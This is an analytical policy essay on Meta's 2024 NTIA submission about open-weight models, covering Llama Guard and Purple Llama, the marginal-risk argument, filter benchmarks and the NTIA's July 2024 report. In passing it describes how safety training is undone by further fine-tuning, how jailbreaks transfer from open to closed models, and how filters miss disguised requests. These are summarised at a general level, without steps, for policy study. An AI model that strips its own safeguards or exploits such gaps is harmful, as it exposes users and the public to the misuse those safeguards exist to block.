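Meta therefore needs one of two further assumptions to conclude from the tools' safety benefits that the release of weights need not concern policymakers. The first is that people who would misuse Llama mostly do so through services run by responsible deployers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which Meta cited, explains that people may run open models on their own machines, on general cloud services or through dedicated hosting companies. The hosting companies know which models they run and might work with developers on monitoring. Monitoring is hardest when people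 run a model on their own machines, as a fraudster wary of detection has good reason to do. The paper does not report how common each route is, and Meta gave the NTIA no figures on how much Llama use took place on private computers or how many deployers had installed Llama Guard.

Otherwise Meta has to assume that open weights give hostile deployers little that they could not get elsewhere. This is the marginal-risk argument, and it does not involve the tools. On the most favourable reading, Meta offers Purple Llama to deal with harm that deployers want to prevent, and the marginal-risk argument as the reason not to worry much about harm that they intend.

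Meta asked for responsibility to be divided among foundation model providers, downstream developers, deployers and end users (p. 38), and this division does not depend on the tools either. Kapoor and colleagues agree with Meta on one point, that making an open developer answer for everything done with its model downstream would be very hard, perhaps impossible, because the developer cannot monitor or prohibit that use. Criminal law already works this way for many tools, punishing the fraudster and not the maker of the printer. But this helps only if the police can identify the offender and punishment afterwards is an adequate response to the harm, which it may be for a scam letter but would not be for a biological weapon.

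Kapoor and colleagues also noted that nobody had settled who is responsible for what with open models, and asked developers to state which safety practices they carry out themselves and which they leave to deployers. Meta's Responsible Use Guide did some of this. In its submission, Meta called for clear boundaries but did not propose where to draw them.

Public scrutiny also supports Meta's argument less than Meta wanted. The reports Meta received about Llama 2 improved the next model and the tools, but not the copies already downloaded. Outsiders can also find many faults without the weights. Meta itself cited a recent study that found ways past the safety training of both closed and open models (p. 25), and it told the NTIA that testers can attack a model with only an ordinary user's access (p. 36). It argued, reasonably, that weights allow deeper and more reliable analysis. That benefit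 should be weighed against the risk of release, but it does not mean that release has no effect on risk.

In some cases, Meta treated the decision whether to release a model as a safety measure in its own right, used when safeguards were not ready. It had withheld the weights of Audiobox, a model that generates speech and sound, because people might use it to impersonate voices, and had given access only to a small group of researchers (p. 9). It had also not released a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. It wrote that releasing highly advanced models to researchers first might allow time to understand and reduce the risks (p. 8). Meta reserved these decisions for itself, case by case, and again named no level of capability at which it would withhold a model.

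On standardising safety tools, Meta wrote that it had made both Purple Llama components available as open source so that other model providers could use them "for their own safety fine-tuning" (p. 32). But Llama Guard's licence appears to forbid this use for models outside the Llama family.

### Marginal risk as Meta used it

Kapoor and colleagues published their paper on 27 February 2024, the day after the NTIA's notice appeared, and Meta cited it as the source for its marginal-risk analysis (p. 15). Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, was one of the paper's 25 authors, most of whom worked at universities and non-profits. Meta did not mention that she was a co-author. She was also vice-chair of the board of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose guidance on releasing models Meta repeatedly recommended to the NTIA as a basis for common standards. Because of her roles,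 neither document was wholly independent support for Meta's position, though this does not make them unreliable.

The paper by Kapoor and colleagues sets out six steps for assessing a particular kind of deliberate misuse:

- identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
- establish how large the risk already is without open models;
- describe the defences that already exist;
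- look for evidence of what open models add to the risk;
- ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition;
- state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Meta applied this to phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. It wrote that phishing existed long before language models, that criminals do not need a model to write the messages, and that a message causes harm only when someone acts on it. Defences such as multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, work no matter who or what wrote the message. Language models can also help to detect phishing (p. 15).

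This covers most of the steps but not the fourth. Any phishing message, whoever or whatever wrote it, does harm only when someone acts on it, so the observation does not show whether more people would be deceived if convincing messages became cheaper to produce. Meta itself noted that models could generate sophisticated messages "at scale", which is where an added risk would be most likely to appear. It did not estimate the effect or state any uncertainty.

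Phishing was also a favourable example for Meta. Kapoor and colleagues assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models low at the time for software that finds security weaknesses, partly because defenders can use the same software. They found the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image generators let non-experts make such images of particular people, and users can easily get round the safeguards. Llama 2 produced only text, so this finding did not apply to it, but the NTIA had asked about open models in general.

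Kapoor and colleagues' main finding was that current research could not characterise the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse. Of seven earlier studies of misuse, six had left out or only partly completed some of the framework's steps. This lack of evidence does not show that the marginal risk is small, so the argument depends on which side has to provide evidence. Kapoor and colleagues leaned towards Meta's side, since they wanted governments to consider further intervention only after research had shown a significant marginal risk. Anyone more concerned that a release cannot be undone, as the two senators were in 2023, would want the evidence before release. The six steps cannot settle this disagreement. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that theirs was "not a complete framework for making release decisions", because it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for dangers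 nobody has thought of yet.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. It adds that a comparison made at release cannot show how much harm a model will do later, because users can retrain it and weaken its protections. Meta's method requires this kind of comparison, but its submission did not specify who should repeat it after a model's release.

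### Whether MLCommons was standardising the safeguards

After introducing Llama Guard on page 3, Meta wrote that its safeguards "are now being standardized by MLCommons and the open source community". MLCommons is a consortium of companies and academics best known for tests of how fast computers run AI. It had founded a working group on AI safety at the end of 2023, and Meta staff took part. If an independent body had been turning Llama Guard into a standard, deployers would have been likely to use it.

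MLCommons was in fact standardising tests. Thirty pages later, Meta accurately described the group's work as common metrics and benchmarks for measuring the risks of generative AI (p. 33). Deployers use benchmarks to measure how often a model gives unsafe answers, and safeguards to try to prevent those answers.

MLCommons did use Llama Guard in the first version of the benchmark, which it published in April 2024, a few weeks after Meta's submission. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers sent 43,090 prompts to each of 13 models and used Llama Guard to mark the 560,170 answers. They chose it because its weights were open and they could examine how it worked. In this respect, Meta's openness helped an outside body as Meta had argued it would.

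Llama Guard flagged 4.8 per cent of the answers as unsafe. Three trained annotators then judged a sample of 1,320 answers, half of which Llama Guard had flagged. They found 358 of the 660 flagged answers unsafe (54 per cent), along with 88 of the 660 it had passed. Vidgen and colleagues weighted these results to match the full set of answers and calculated an accuracy of 85.6 per cent, which they considered sufficient for a trial version.

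That accuracy figure is misleading because most of the answers were safe. With the same weighting, about 15 per cent of all the answers were unsafe, so a marker that passed everything would have been right about 85 per cent of the time. Llama Guard would have caught only about one unsafe answer in six. These are rough estimates, since the researchers spread their sample across models and types of harm instead of drawing it at random. Some of the errors may also reflect different definitions of "unsafe", as Meta had trained the filter on its own categories. Even so, the first independent use of Llama Guard at this scale gave little support to the idea that it was ready to be a standard safeguard. Vidgen and colleagues did not claim that their own benchmark was ready either, and warned that this version "should not be used to assess the safety of AI systems".

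MLCommons released the full benchmark, AILuminate, in December 2024, and insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) listed Meta among the companies whose experts had worked on it. By then Llama Guard was no longer the only evaluator. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILuminate* that relying on a single ready-made evaluator could introduce bias, especially if it favoured models from its own developer. They replaced it with a group of models that judge each answer together. Llama Guard was one of several filters they considered. MLCommons keeps the final selection secret so that developers cannot use the same models as a filter and earn a perfect score without being perfectly safe.

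The AILuminate benchmark produced a shared list of harms that makers of filters could use. When Meta built Llama Guard, it made up its own sample categories because, as Inan and colleagues put it, there was "no one standard". AILuminate defines 12 categories, from violent crime to unqualified medical or legal advice, and describes which answers are acceptable in each. Ghosh and colleagues also supported part of Meta's case by advising users of open models to install the whole recommended system, including any safety filters, for the best results.

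By 2026, MLCommons had reported that two international standards on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised methods. In February 2026 it announced a programme to test AI systems and give them a risk label that buyers can understand. MLCommons' *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026) names KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm among the backers, but not Meta. Meta was right that MLCommons would produce standards but wrong about what they would cover, since nothing in these announcements makes Llama Guard or any other filter a standard.

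### Benchmarks and recommendations

Meta praised its own benchmark and the work of MLCommons, but it told the NTIA that it was "premature to require specific measurements and benchmarks" (pp. 29 and 30). It argued that researchers did not yet agree on how to measure certain risks, so a mandate would lock in unreliable metrics that would soon be out of date. Meta said a mandate would also lead to fragmented approaches that made it impossible to compare models. It wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, to standardise threat models and evaluations first.

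The state of the field in 2024 supports this. MLCommons' own researchers thought their first benchmark unfit for judging real systems, and Llama Guard's poor marking shows how far a mandatory test might have gone wrong. But consensus can take a long time. In February 2026, almost two years after Meta's submission, NIST (2026) reported that its AI centre had recently released draft best practices for automated benchmark evaluations for public comment. Meta's position also weakened its own evidence, because if there was no agreed way to measure safety, the NTIA had no agreed way to check how much Purple Llama improved it.

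Meta closed with seven recommendations for the US government, the first six on page 47 and the last on page 48:

1. Keep restrictions on open-source AI to a minimum, so that open models can support American leadership and serve the public, including through use across the federal government.
2. When weighing the benefits of open models against their marginal risks, focus on the responsible development of all AI models.
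3. Fund the work under President Biden's executive order properly, in particular the new US AI Safety Institute.
4. Speed up the institute's work and sign a framework agreement with its counterparts abroad.
5. Support bipartisan legislation that creates common national standards, drawing on the White House commitments and the work of federal agencies, academics and industry.
6. Make responsible open source a central part of foreign and trade policy.
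7. Protect American companies from foreign governments that discriminate against them, restrict the release of their technology or force them to hand over model files.

In its second recommendation, Meta refers to responsible "development", although it had twice written "deployment" when stating its main conclusion. The difference matters because the models that companies like Meta develop are mostly deployed by others. With either word, the recommendation draws attention away from the release of the weights, the last step that a developer fully controls.

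In its seven recommendations, Meta did not mention Purple Llama or ask deployers to install a safeguard. It opposed new binding rules "at this time" (p. 41), so using filters would remain voluntary. It did accept that governments using AI for social security, policing or military purposes should meet higher standards of risk assessment and accountability (p. 43), whether or not the model was open.

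## Critics' objections, and the evidence on deployer-side safeguards

A sceptic of Meta's argument could object that optional tools do nothing to stop a deployer who wants to cause harm. Well-meaning deployers may never install the tools, which may miss harm even when they are installed. A sceptic could also suspect that Meta built them mainly to look responsible. In the NTIA's consultation, several organisations raised the objection about hostile deployers, including some that supported open models, but they were writing about open weights in general, not Purple Llama. Evidence on the tools' accuracy came later, mostly in 2026, and there is hardly any evidence on whether deployers install them.

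### Harm that the deployer wants

In a May 2024 comment, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps defend government networks and essential services, sorted the harms of foundation models into two classes according to what the deployer wants. *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, a post on CISA's blog by two of its officials, Cable and Black, explained the reasoning a month later. It describes one class as harm the deployer seeks, such as a cyberattack or fake sexual images of a real person. The other is harm the deployer would rather avoid, such as a security hole in a model that an operator of critical infrastructure uses. This section calls the two classes intended harm and unwanted harm.

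Whether a harm counts as intended or unwanted depends on the aim of whoever runs the model, even if someone else writes the prompt. If a customer gets a bank's chatbot to write a scam letter, the harm is unwanted because the bank is the deployer. The harm would be intended if the customer used their own copy of Llama to write the same letter, because the customer would then be the deployer.

Cable and Black were hopeful about preventing harm that the deployer doesn't want, because the deployer then wants the protection to work. They thought this kind of harm deserved as much attention as deliberate abuse, which had dominated the debate. They wrote that malicious deployers will "inevitably" get round many protections. Against deliberate abuse, they mostly suggested remedies outside the finished model. Developers can filter the training data so that a model never learns to make certain images,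 society can support victims, and software companies can write programs that resist common attacks, whoever or whatever launches them.

CyberSecEval, one of Meta's tools, can do a little to reduce intentional harm. Its insecure-code test helps companies choose coding models that write fewer security holes, which leaves attackers fewer to exploit, whichever AI model they use. Nobody seems to have measured this effect. Llama Guard has no similar indirect use, because it acts only on the conversations of deployers who run it.

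Developers can do little about hostile deployers because safety training is easy to undo, as *BadLlama* showed. Withers (2024) explained why in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank. Current methods teach a model to refuse but largely leave the underlying ability in place, so a little further training brings it back.

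The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group that opposed broad restrictions on open models, argued that almost all software users want security patches, but corrections to AI models often suppress an ability. People who want that ability have a reason to keep the old version or make a worse one. So even if Meta improves its models and filters quickly, the users who cause the most concern have the least reason to update.

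Users can also add abilities that the developer left out. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* describes the case of Evo, an open model that designs DNA and proteins. For safety, its developers had excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from the training data. Less than a month after the release, outsiders had trained Evo further on the protein shells of a type of virus that infects humans. This example was benign, because medical researchers use these viruses to deliver gene therapy, but it supported the Center's conclusion that a developer's choice to leave out dangerous capabilities is "far from final" once the weights are public. Safety tests run before release therefore don't cover the versions that users later modify.

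The same researchers reported that several small studies had found no statistically significant advantage for people with language models over people with a search engine in planning biological attacks. They worried about later models, however, and suggested that the government consider whether narrowly targeted export controls on models with dangerous biological abilities might be justified in the future. They also acknowledged the wider benefits of openness.

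OpenAI cited a real case to the NTIA, in which it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt several hacking groups linked to foreign states that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A note in the NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that concluded the consultation, reproduces OpenAI's comment that this "would not have been possible" with public weights. The hackers could have run the models on their own machines without ever dealing with OpenAI. The argument suited OpenAI's business, which sells access to closed models, but the technical point is sound, and Meta had conceded that it knew of no dependable way to regain control of released weights.

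### The replies, and how far they go

Defenders of open weights can reply that closed models are also vulnerable to hostile users. Their weights may leak, as Meta had argued, and users can bypass their safeguards without stealing the weights. The NTIA cited a method that researchers found for breaking Llama 2's safety training, which also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. Other researchers removed GPT-4's protections by paying to train it further through OpenAI's own service.

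This reply only narrows the gap between open and closed models. The operator of a closed model can inspect the data that customers submit for further training, add safety examples to it, and ban customers who keep attacking. None of this works reliably on weights that a user holds. Some attacks on closed models also start from open ones. Researchers have looked for weaknesses in Vicuna, a chatbot descended from Llama, and then tested whether GPT-4 shared them. The Center for Democracy & Technology counted this as a benefit because it lets outsiders audit closed systems. Withers observed that full access seems to help people find particularly strong attacks. Both are right, and the same research helps auditors and attackers.

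The NTIA drew a different lesson from OpenAI's case. The hackers used closed models when open ones were available, which suggests that adversaries will not always prefer open weights. They probably did so because GPT-4 was better than anything they could download. If so, OpenAI's power to close their accounts mattered because of that gap in quality, and it would matter less if the gap were small. Commenters' estimates of open models' lag ranged from about six months to a year and a half, and Withers expected rising costs and secrecy to widen it.

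Advocates of release could treat this as a reason to stop worrying, because control over closed models then achieves less. Opponents could answer that it achieves less only because somebody published a strong alternative. The disagreement depends on whether another developer would have released an equally good model anyway, in which case one company's restraint achieves little.

The most substantial reply is that open models help defenders too. Cable and Black pointed to the long debate over publishing security tools that both defenders and attackers can use. They wrote that security professionals generally agree that publication does more good than harm, partly because attackers often obtain the tools anyway. A company can also adapt an open model to look for intrusions and run it on sensitive records without sending them to an outside provider.

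Withers thought the comparison with open-source software had limits. Publishing source code lets more people find and fix its flaws, but much of the danger from an AI model comes from what its operator chooses to do with it, which publication does not fix. People also cannot read weights as they can read code. The comparison therefore works best for software vulnerabilities, where the ability to find a flaw also lets the owner fix it, and is weak for fraud or fake sexual images, where the victims have nothing to fix.

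Criminals had begun to use Meta's models by the time of the consultation. The NTIA cited a February 2024 press report, based on work by the security company CrowdStrike, that Llama 2 had helped attackers obtain employees' login details. A single incident cannot show how much difference the model made, since the attackers might have succeeded with another model.

These replies defend releasing weights, not Purple Llama. The critics are right about the tools when harm is intended, whatever one concludes about open models in general.

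### Whether deployers install the tools

A filter can work against unwanted harm, but only if somebody installs it. Nobody appears to have published how many Llama deployers run Llama Guard, or any filter at all. When Meta launched Purple Llama, it reported more than 100 million downloads of Llama models, a figure that includes repeat downloads and experiments that never became products. It gave no comparable figure for the use of its safety tools. The partners it named at the launch had shown they were willing to cooperate, but their customers may or may not have turned a filter on.

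The nearest thing to evidence on deployers' attitudes comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology's interviews with companies that build on foundation models. These companies said that safety measures inside a model could make it harder to stress-test their own products and build checks suited to them. That fits Meta's case for a separate filter with an adjustable policy. It also suggests that some deployers write their own checks, so the share using Llama Guard, which is unknown, would understate the share with some protection. The Center had not yet published the research, and companies that agree to discuss safety with a civil liberties group may be more careful than most.

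Well-meaning deployers also have a reason to install a filter, though they may not know it. The Center for Democracy & Technology cited research showing that further training for harmless purposes can weaken a model's safety training. A company that trains Llama on its customer-service records may unintentionally end up with a model that refuses less. Further training of the chatbot does not change a separate filter. This is probably the strongest technical argument for what Meta calls system-level safety, and it applies most to deployers who do not realise that their model's safety training has weakened.

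Cost is unlikely to deter many deployers from using filters. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) measured the speed and cost of dozens of them. Checking a thousand prompts and their answers with Llama Guard 4, a later, 12-billion-parameter version of Meta's filter, cost about 15 cents. Each check took about a third of a second, a delay users may notice when the software checks both the prompt and the answer.

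False alarms may matter more. Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless prompts in that test. If, hypothetically, one in a thousand prompts sent to a company's chatbot were harmful, then among 100,000 prompts the filter would catch about 70 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 2,000 harmless ones. A company that blocked them all would turn away many more legitimate users than malicious ones, so it might log the verdicts instead or switch the filter off. The 2 per cent rate is based on only 300 harmless prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be about 1 to 4 per cent.

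### How much the filters catch

Independent tests matter because companies that sell filters also publish rankings. Guardrails AI, one such company, compared 24 systems in 2025, and its own products came top in most categories. None of the BELLS-O researchers sells a filter, and Britain's AI Security Institute helped fund their work. An earlier round of the project found that general-purpose language models, when simply asked whether a request was harmful, did better than commercial filters.

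For the 2026 round, Waibl and colleagues used 1,400 prompts, 1,100 of them harmful, and 1,300 pairs of prompts and answers, 1,000 of them harmful. They left out borderline cases. They wrote some of the prompts themselves, took others from existing collections and had a model generate the rest. They then reworded the generated prompts so that no filter could score well just by recognising that model's style. They ran each filter five times. The table gives overall results for Llama Guard 4 and a few of its rivals.

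| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 74.1% | 2.3% | 69.9% | 0.7% |
| Nvidia's guard model, based on Llama 3.1 | 87.6% | 0.1% | 87.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2, asked to act as a filter | 89.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters, strict setting) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% |

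Llama Guard 4 missed about three in ten harmful prompts and ranked 20th of the 24 systems tested on prompts. It missed fewer than one in five harmful answers but still ranked 20th of 23. A deployer who used it to check both prompts and answers would catch at least as much as the better check alone, which caught roughly 82 per cent on this material.

The results support the idea of deployer-side filters much more than they support Meta's filters. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has open weights and runs on a deployer's own hardware. Its lead depends partly on its strict setting, which counts "controversial" material as harmful. On the looser setting, it caught 82.3 per cent of harmful prompts. Nvidia's filter, which is built on one of Meta's open models, outperformed Meta's. This is the kind of outside improvement that Meta had told the NTIA to expect from openness.

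In a second test, reported in *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 18 guard models, including several generations of Llama Guard, on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts. Many of the prompts were harmful requests that an attacker had disguised. Three large language models labelled each item by majority vote. Each guard model's score was its F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 100.

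On prompts, the original Llama Guard of 2023 scored 39.9, Llama Guard 2 scored 70.5, and the larger version of Llama Guard 3 scored 73.1, but Llama Guard 4 scored only 66.5. The best model, PolyGuard, scored 91.2. On the chatbots' answers, Llama Guard 4 scored 62.9 and the best model scored 86.1.

About 57 per cent of the prompts were unsafe, so a useless filter that flagged every prompt would have an F1 score of roughly 73. Llama Guard 4 scored lower than that but was more useful, because it let some harmless prompts through. The comparison between filters is therefore more informative than their individual scores, and it supports BELLS-O's finding that Meta's filter had fallen well behind. It also weakens Meta's assurance that its tools improve over time, because a deployer who moved from the third version of Llama Guard to the fourth would have done worse on this test.

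Wu and colleagues also examined the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer, a type of text that barely existed when Meta designed Llama Guard. This reasoning may contain dangerous detail even when the final answer is a refusal. Llama Guard 4 scored 50.7 on this text, against 84.3 for the best model. A deployer whose product shows users the model's reasoning would need a check that the original two-step design did not include.

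Both tests may be somewhat unfair to Llama Guard, because each team applied its own definition of harm, while Llama Guard judges by the policy in its instructions. One request labeled harmful in BELLS-O was about taking credit for a colleague's work, which many companies would not ask a filter to block. A deployer can rewrite the policy, which might raise the scores.

The tests overstate the performance of all the filters in other ways too. Waibl and colleagues did not study attackers who spread a request over a long conversation, systems that act on their own, or real customer traffic. Meta had conceded to the NTIA that such classifiers could not yet withstand repeated attacks. The results also do not show how much a filter adds to a chatbot's own refusals. If the disguised requests that get past the safety training also get past the filter, the two together are weaker than one would expect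 from their separate scores.

The evidence is more encouraging on prompt injection, the attack Willison had criticised Meta for neglecting. In BELLS-O, the specialised detector PIGuard caught 92 per cent of these attacks across two collections and flagged only 0.3 per cent of harmless text. So by 2026 a deployer could buy or download some protection against such attacks.

### An example with invented numbers

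A little arithmetic shows how the objections about hostile deployers, adoption and accuracy fit together. Call the unwanted harm that would occur without any filters U, and the intended harm I. Let a be the share of unwanted harm that arises at deployers who have installed a filter, and c the share of harm at those deployers that the filter stops. Filters then remove U × a × c, and the harm that remains is

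U(1 − ac) + I.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that unwanted harm (U) and intended harm (I) are 100 units each, that half of the unwanted harm arises at deployers with a filter (a = 0.5), and that the filter stops 80 per cent of that half (c = 0.8). The filters remove 40 of the 200 units, leaving 60 of unwanted harm and all 100 of intended harm. Perfect filters at every well-meaning deployer would still leave the 100 units of intended harm.

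| Invented case | U | I | a | c | Harm remaining, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 160 |
| Better filter | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 152.5 |
| More deployers install it | 100 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 136 |
| Perfect filter, everyone well-meaning installs it | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Mostly unwanted harm | 180 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 128 |
| Mostly intended harm | 20 | 180 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 192 |

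The last two rows use the same filter and adoption as the first, but the remaining harm is 128 in one and 192 in the other. The balance between unwanted and intended harm matters most, and nobody has measured it for Llama. Purple Llama will seem valuable to someone who thinks most harm comes from careless products, and nearly irrelevant to someone who thinks it comes from criminals with private copies.

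In the starting case, getting more deployers to install the filter achieves more than improving it. That favours making filters the default at companies that host open models for others, since one decision there covers many customers. Default filters would matter less if most deployers already had one, which is another reason the lack of adoption figures is a serious problem.

Several other facts could change the result:

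- Careless deployers may cause most of the unwanted harm and also be the least likely to install anything. Half of all deployers might have a filter while a, which counts harm and not companies, was far below 0.5.
- Some people whom a filter blocks will run the model themselves. If a quarter of the harm that the filter stops simply moves elsewhere, the starting case leaves 170 units instead of 160.
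- A unit of harm may conceal great differences. If intended harm includes even a small chance of a biological attack, no plausible improvement in a or c makes up for it.
- Open models may help defenders enough to reduce I, as CISA's experience with security tools suggests they could.

The formula gives the harm that remains after filtering, but a regulator would also need to subtract the harm that would have happened without open weights. If criminals could have caused 80 of the 100 units of intended harm with closed models or ordinary software, releasing the weights accounts for 20. Closed models also cause unwanted harm, so a regulator would have to make the same subtraction from U.

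### Whether the tools were publicity

Safety-washing is presenting work as a safety measure mainly to gain reputation or avoid regulation. Nobody appears to have accused Purple Llama of it by name in print. Willison, its most pointed early critic, complained about what the tools left out, not about Meta's motives. Others have made similar criticisms of Meta or the industry that are easy to mistake for this one.

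David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee, told senators in September 2024 that the company's Responsible AI team no longer existed. In the same testimony he wrote, "Voluntary self-regulation is a myth" (Harris, 2024, *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*). As an example, he said that Facebook cut back on viral videos in 2018 to favour posts from friends and family, TikTok filled the gap, and Facebook and Instagram later went back to short videos to recover their audience. He called the White House commitments "positive steps" but not enough. He did not mention Purple Llama or safety-washing.

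Harris argued that a company can adopt a safety measure sincerely and still have to abandon it when a less careful rival gains customers. Meta had used similar reasoning about foreign competitors to argue against restrictions. Harris concluded that Congress should bind all companies at once, through measures including legal liability for AI products. He also warned senators that company lobbyists tend to turn each "shall" in a bill into a "may". Purple Llama is likewise optional, since no law or licence term requires a deployer to run a filter.

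Critics have accused Meta by name of open-washing, which means describing a product as open when its terms are not. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, made this accusation over Llama's licence. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, it objects that the licence restricts what people may use the models for and that newer versions exclude people in the European Union. The Decoder's *Meta accused of "open washing" AI models, clashing with open-source purists* adds that Meta might be exploiting regulatory loopholes by defining open source on its own terms. According to ITPro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper*, the accusation returned when Meta sponsored a Linux Foundation study that praised the economic benefits of open-source AI. None of these complaints is about the safety tools.

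In August 2023, four months before Purple Llama existed, David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker examined in *Open (For Business)* how companies use the word "open" to influence what the public and policymakers think about AI and its regulation. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) quoted the paper to the NTIA in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*. In the quoted passage, the three researchers distinguished systems that come with source code, training data and full documentation from those that offer little beyond a download, and noted that many people call the latter "openwashing".

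The benefits of openness in Meta's safety case depend on what a developer publishes. Meta released Llama 2's weights but not its training data. Cable and Black, officials who strongly supported open models, wrote that users of such a model have only a limited ability to find or fix its weaknesses. They concluded that developers who publish weights without data "have a responsibility to ensure the outputs of their models are safe". That gives Meta more responsibility than Meta gave itself.

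Trivedi and Meysenburg also supported open models and thought their benefits outweighed the risks. Like Meta, they wanted the same rules for open and closed models. But they asked for common guardrails and rules requiring transparency and accountability from every developer, while Meta opposed new binding rules for the time being. They also warned that vague talk of "safety" and "risk" could frighten lawmakers into exaggerating the dangers of openness, which would benefit companies that sell access to closed models.

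The suspicion that Purple Llama was a publicity exercise rests on circumstantial evidence. Meta launched it under political pressure, linked it to the White House commitments and cited it to a federal agency that was considering restrictions. Meta said that it wanted to "build trust" in developers who use open models, and a company can want that for commercial reasons. But the tools were real, and Meta listed their weaknesses in its papers. It also published results that reflected badly on its own models, such as Code Llama's compliance with requests to help with cyberattacks, though it would hardly have needed to do so for publicity alone.

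Companies often have mixed motives, and a filter blocks the same prompts whatever its maker hoped to gain. Motives matter more in the long run, because a company that values a tool for its effect on regulators has less reason to maintain it once they lose interest. Outsiders could learn more from Meta's conduct than from its statements. For example, Meta could publish how many deployers use its filters, explain why Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama Guard 3 on an independent test, or show that a poor safety result had delayed a model's release.

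## What the NTIA report accepted and what it did not (July 2024)

The NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024, four months after Meta's submission. It advised President Biden not to restrict the release of model weights for the time being, because it lacked evidence about the risk that open weights add. Meta had asked for this result. The NTIA did not find that the safeguards on open models were adequate, and its report did not mention Purple Llama.

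### How the NTIA decided which risks counted

The NTIA drew on the 332 comments, two public events and talks with outside experts (p. 3). Like Meta, it chose to judge open weights by marginal risk, but it made the idea into a more exact test than Meta had. It applied the test to what the executive order called dual-use foundation models, and took 10 billion parameters as the lower limit for that class. A risk or benefit counted as marginal only if it met three conditions (pp. 10 and 11):

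1. It is larger for open-weight models in the class than for closed ones.
2. It is larger for models in the class than for smaller AI models or for other technology, such as search engines.
3. It comes from models that developers have yet to release, over and above the open models already in circulation.

The NTIA meant the third condition mainly for decisions about restricting weights, because a restriction cannot recall files that people have already downloaded. But the condition also means that once a model is released, the harm it does becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. If scammers already write letters with Llama 2, a new open model adds marginal risk only if it serves them better than Llama 2 does. A series of releases could therefore add a lot of risk in total, even if each one adds only a little.

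Meta had argued that policy should not focus on the release of weights, partly because equally capable open models were available. The NTIA cautioned that a marginal analysis "does not mean that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model" merely because equally unsafe systems exist (p. 10).

The second condition excluded the harm with the strongest evidence. The NTIA found that open image generators had increased the risk of sexual images of children, and of real adults without their consent, beyond what closed models and older technology made possible (p. 25). But these generators are small. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people had used to make such images, has 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of the NTIA's limit. The NTIA cited this as a drawback of restricting large models, since the restriction would miss the models causing this harm (p. 37). It acknowledged that a model's size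 was a poor guide to its abilities and recommended a broader definition for future monitoring.

### What the evidence looked like in 2024

The NTIA found little firm evidence about the large models within its remit. It wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help towards chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could already find on the internet (p. 15). It expected that this might change with models trained on specialised data or better at multi-step reasoning.

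The NTIA called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear. But it thought the largest near-term effect of open weights might be on phishing and similar deception (p. 16), citing an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Meta had used phishing as its example of a small marginal risk. The two agreed more closely on the remedy. Like Meta, the NTIA looked to defences outside the model, such as better email filters (p. 46).

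Meta had also warned that restrictions would hand leadership in AI to other countries. The NTIA accepted part of this argument. It thought American open models could spread American standards and strengthen alliances (p. 22). It also wrote that hostile states could adapt the same models for military and intelligence work, and so get around American export controls on advanced chips (pp. 20 and 21). In a note, it quoted the Center for a New American Security's comment that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to build similar models of their own. The NTIA could not tell how much open models added to what hostile states could do without them.

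Overall, the NTIA report concluded that AI was changing too quickly for anyone to tell whether the marginal risks of open models outweighed their benefits (p. 34).

### The three options and the choice

The NTIA considered three policies. The first was to restrict weights through a ban on publishing certain models, export controls, licences for companies that receive the weights, or a staged release that widens access as evidence comes in (p. 36). Restrictions might keep a model trained on biological data away from would-be weapon makers. But they would hamper outside scrutiny and safety research, could drive investment abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights as speech (p. 37).

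A second option was to monitor open models and build up the ability to respond. That would give the government time to hire experts and allow narrower measures later, but it would cost the government money and impose duties on companies that would burden small ones most (pp. 37 to 39).

The government could also accept openness as it was, or promote it with subsidies and purchasing rules. Under the hands-off approach, industry and researchers would have to find and reduce the risks themselves. The NTIA thought this would limit the government's ability to understand the dangers or prepare for them (p. 39).

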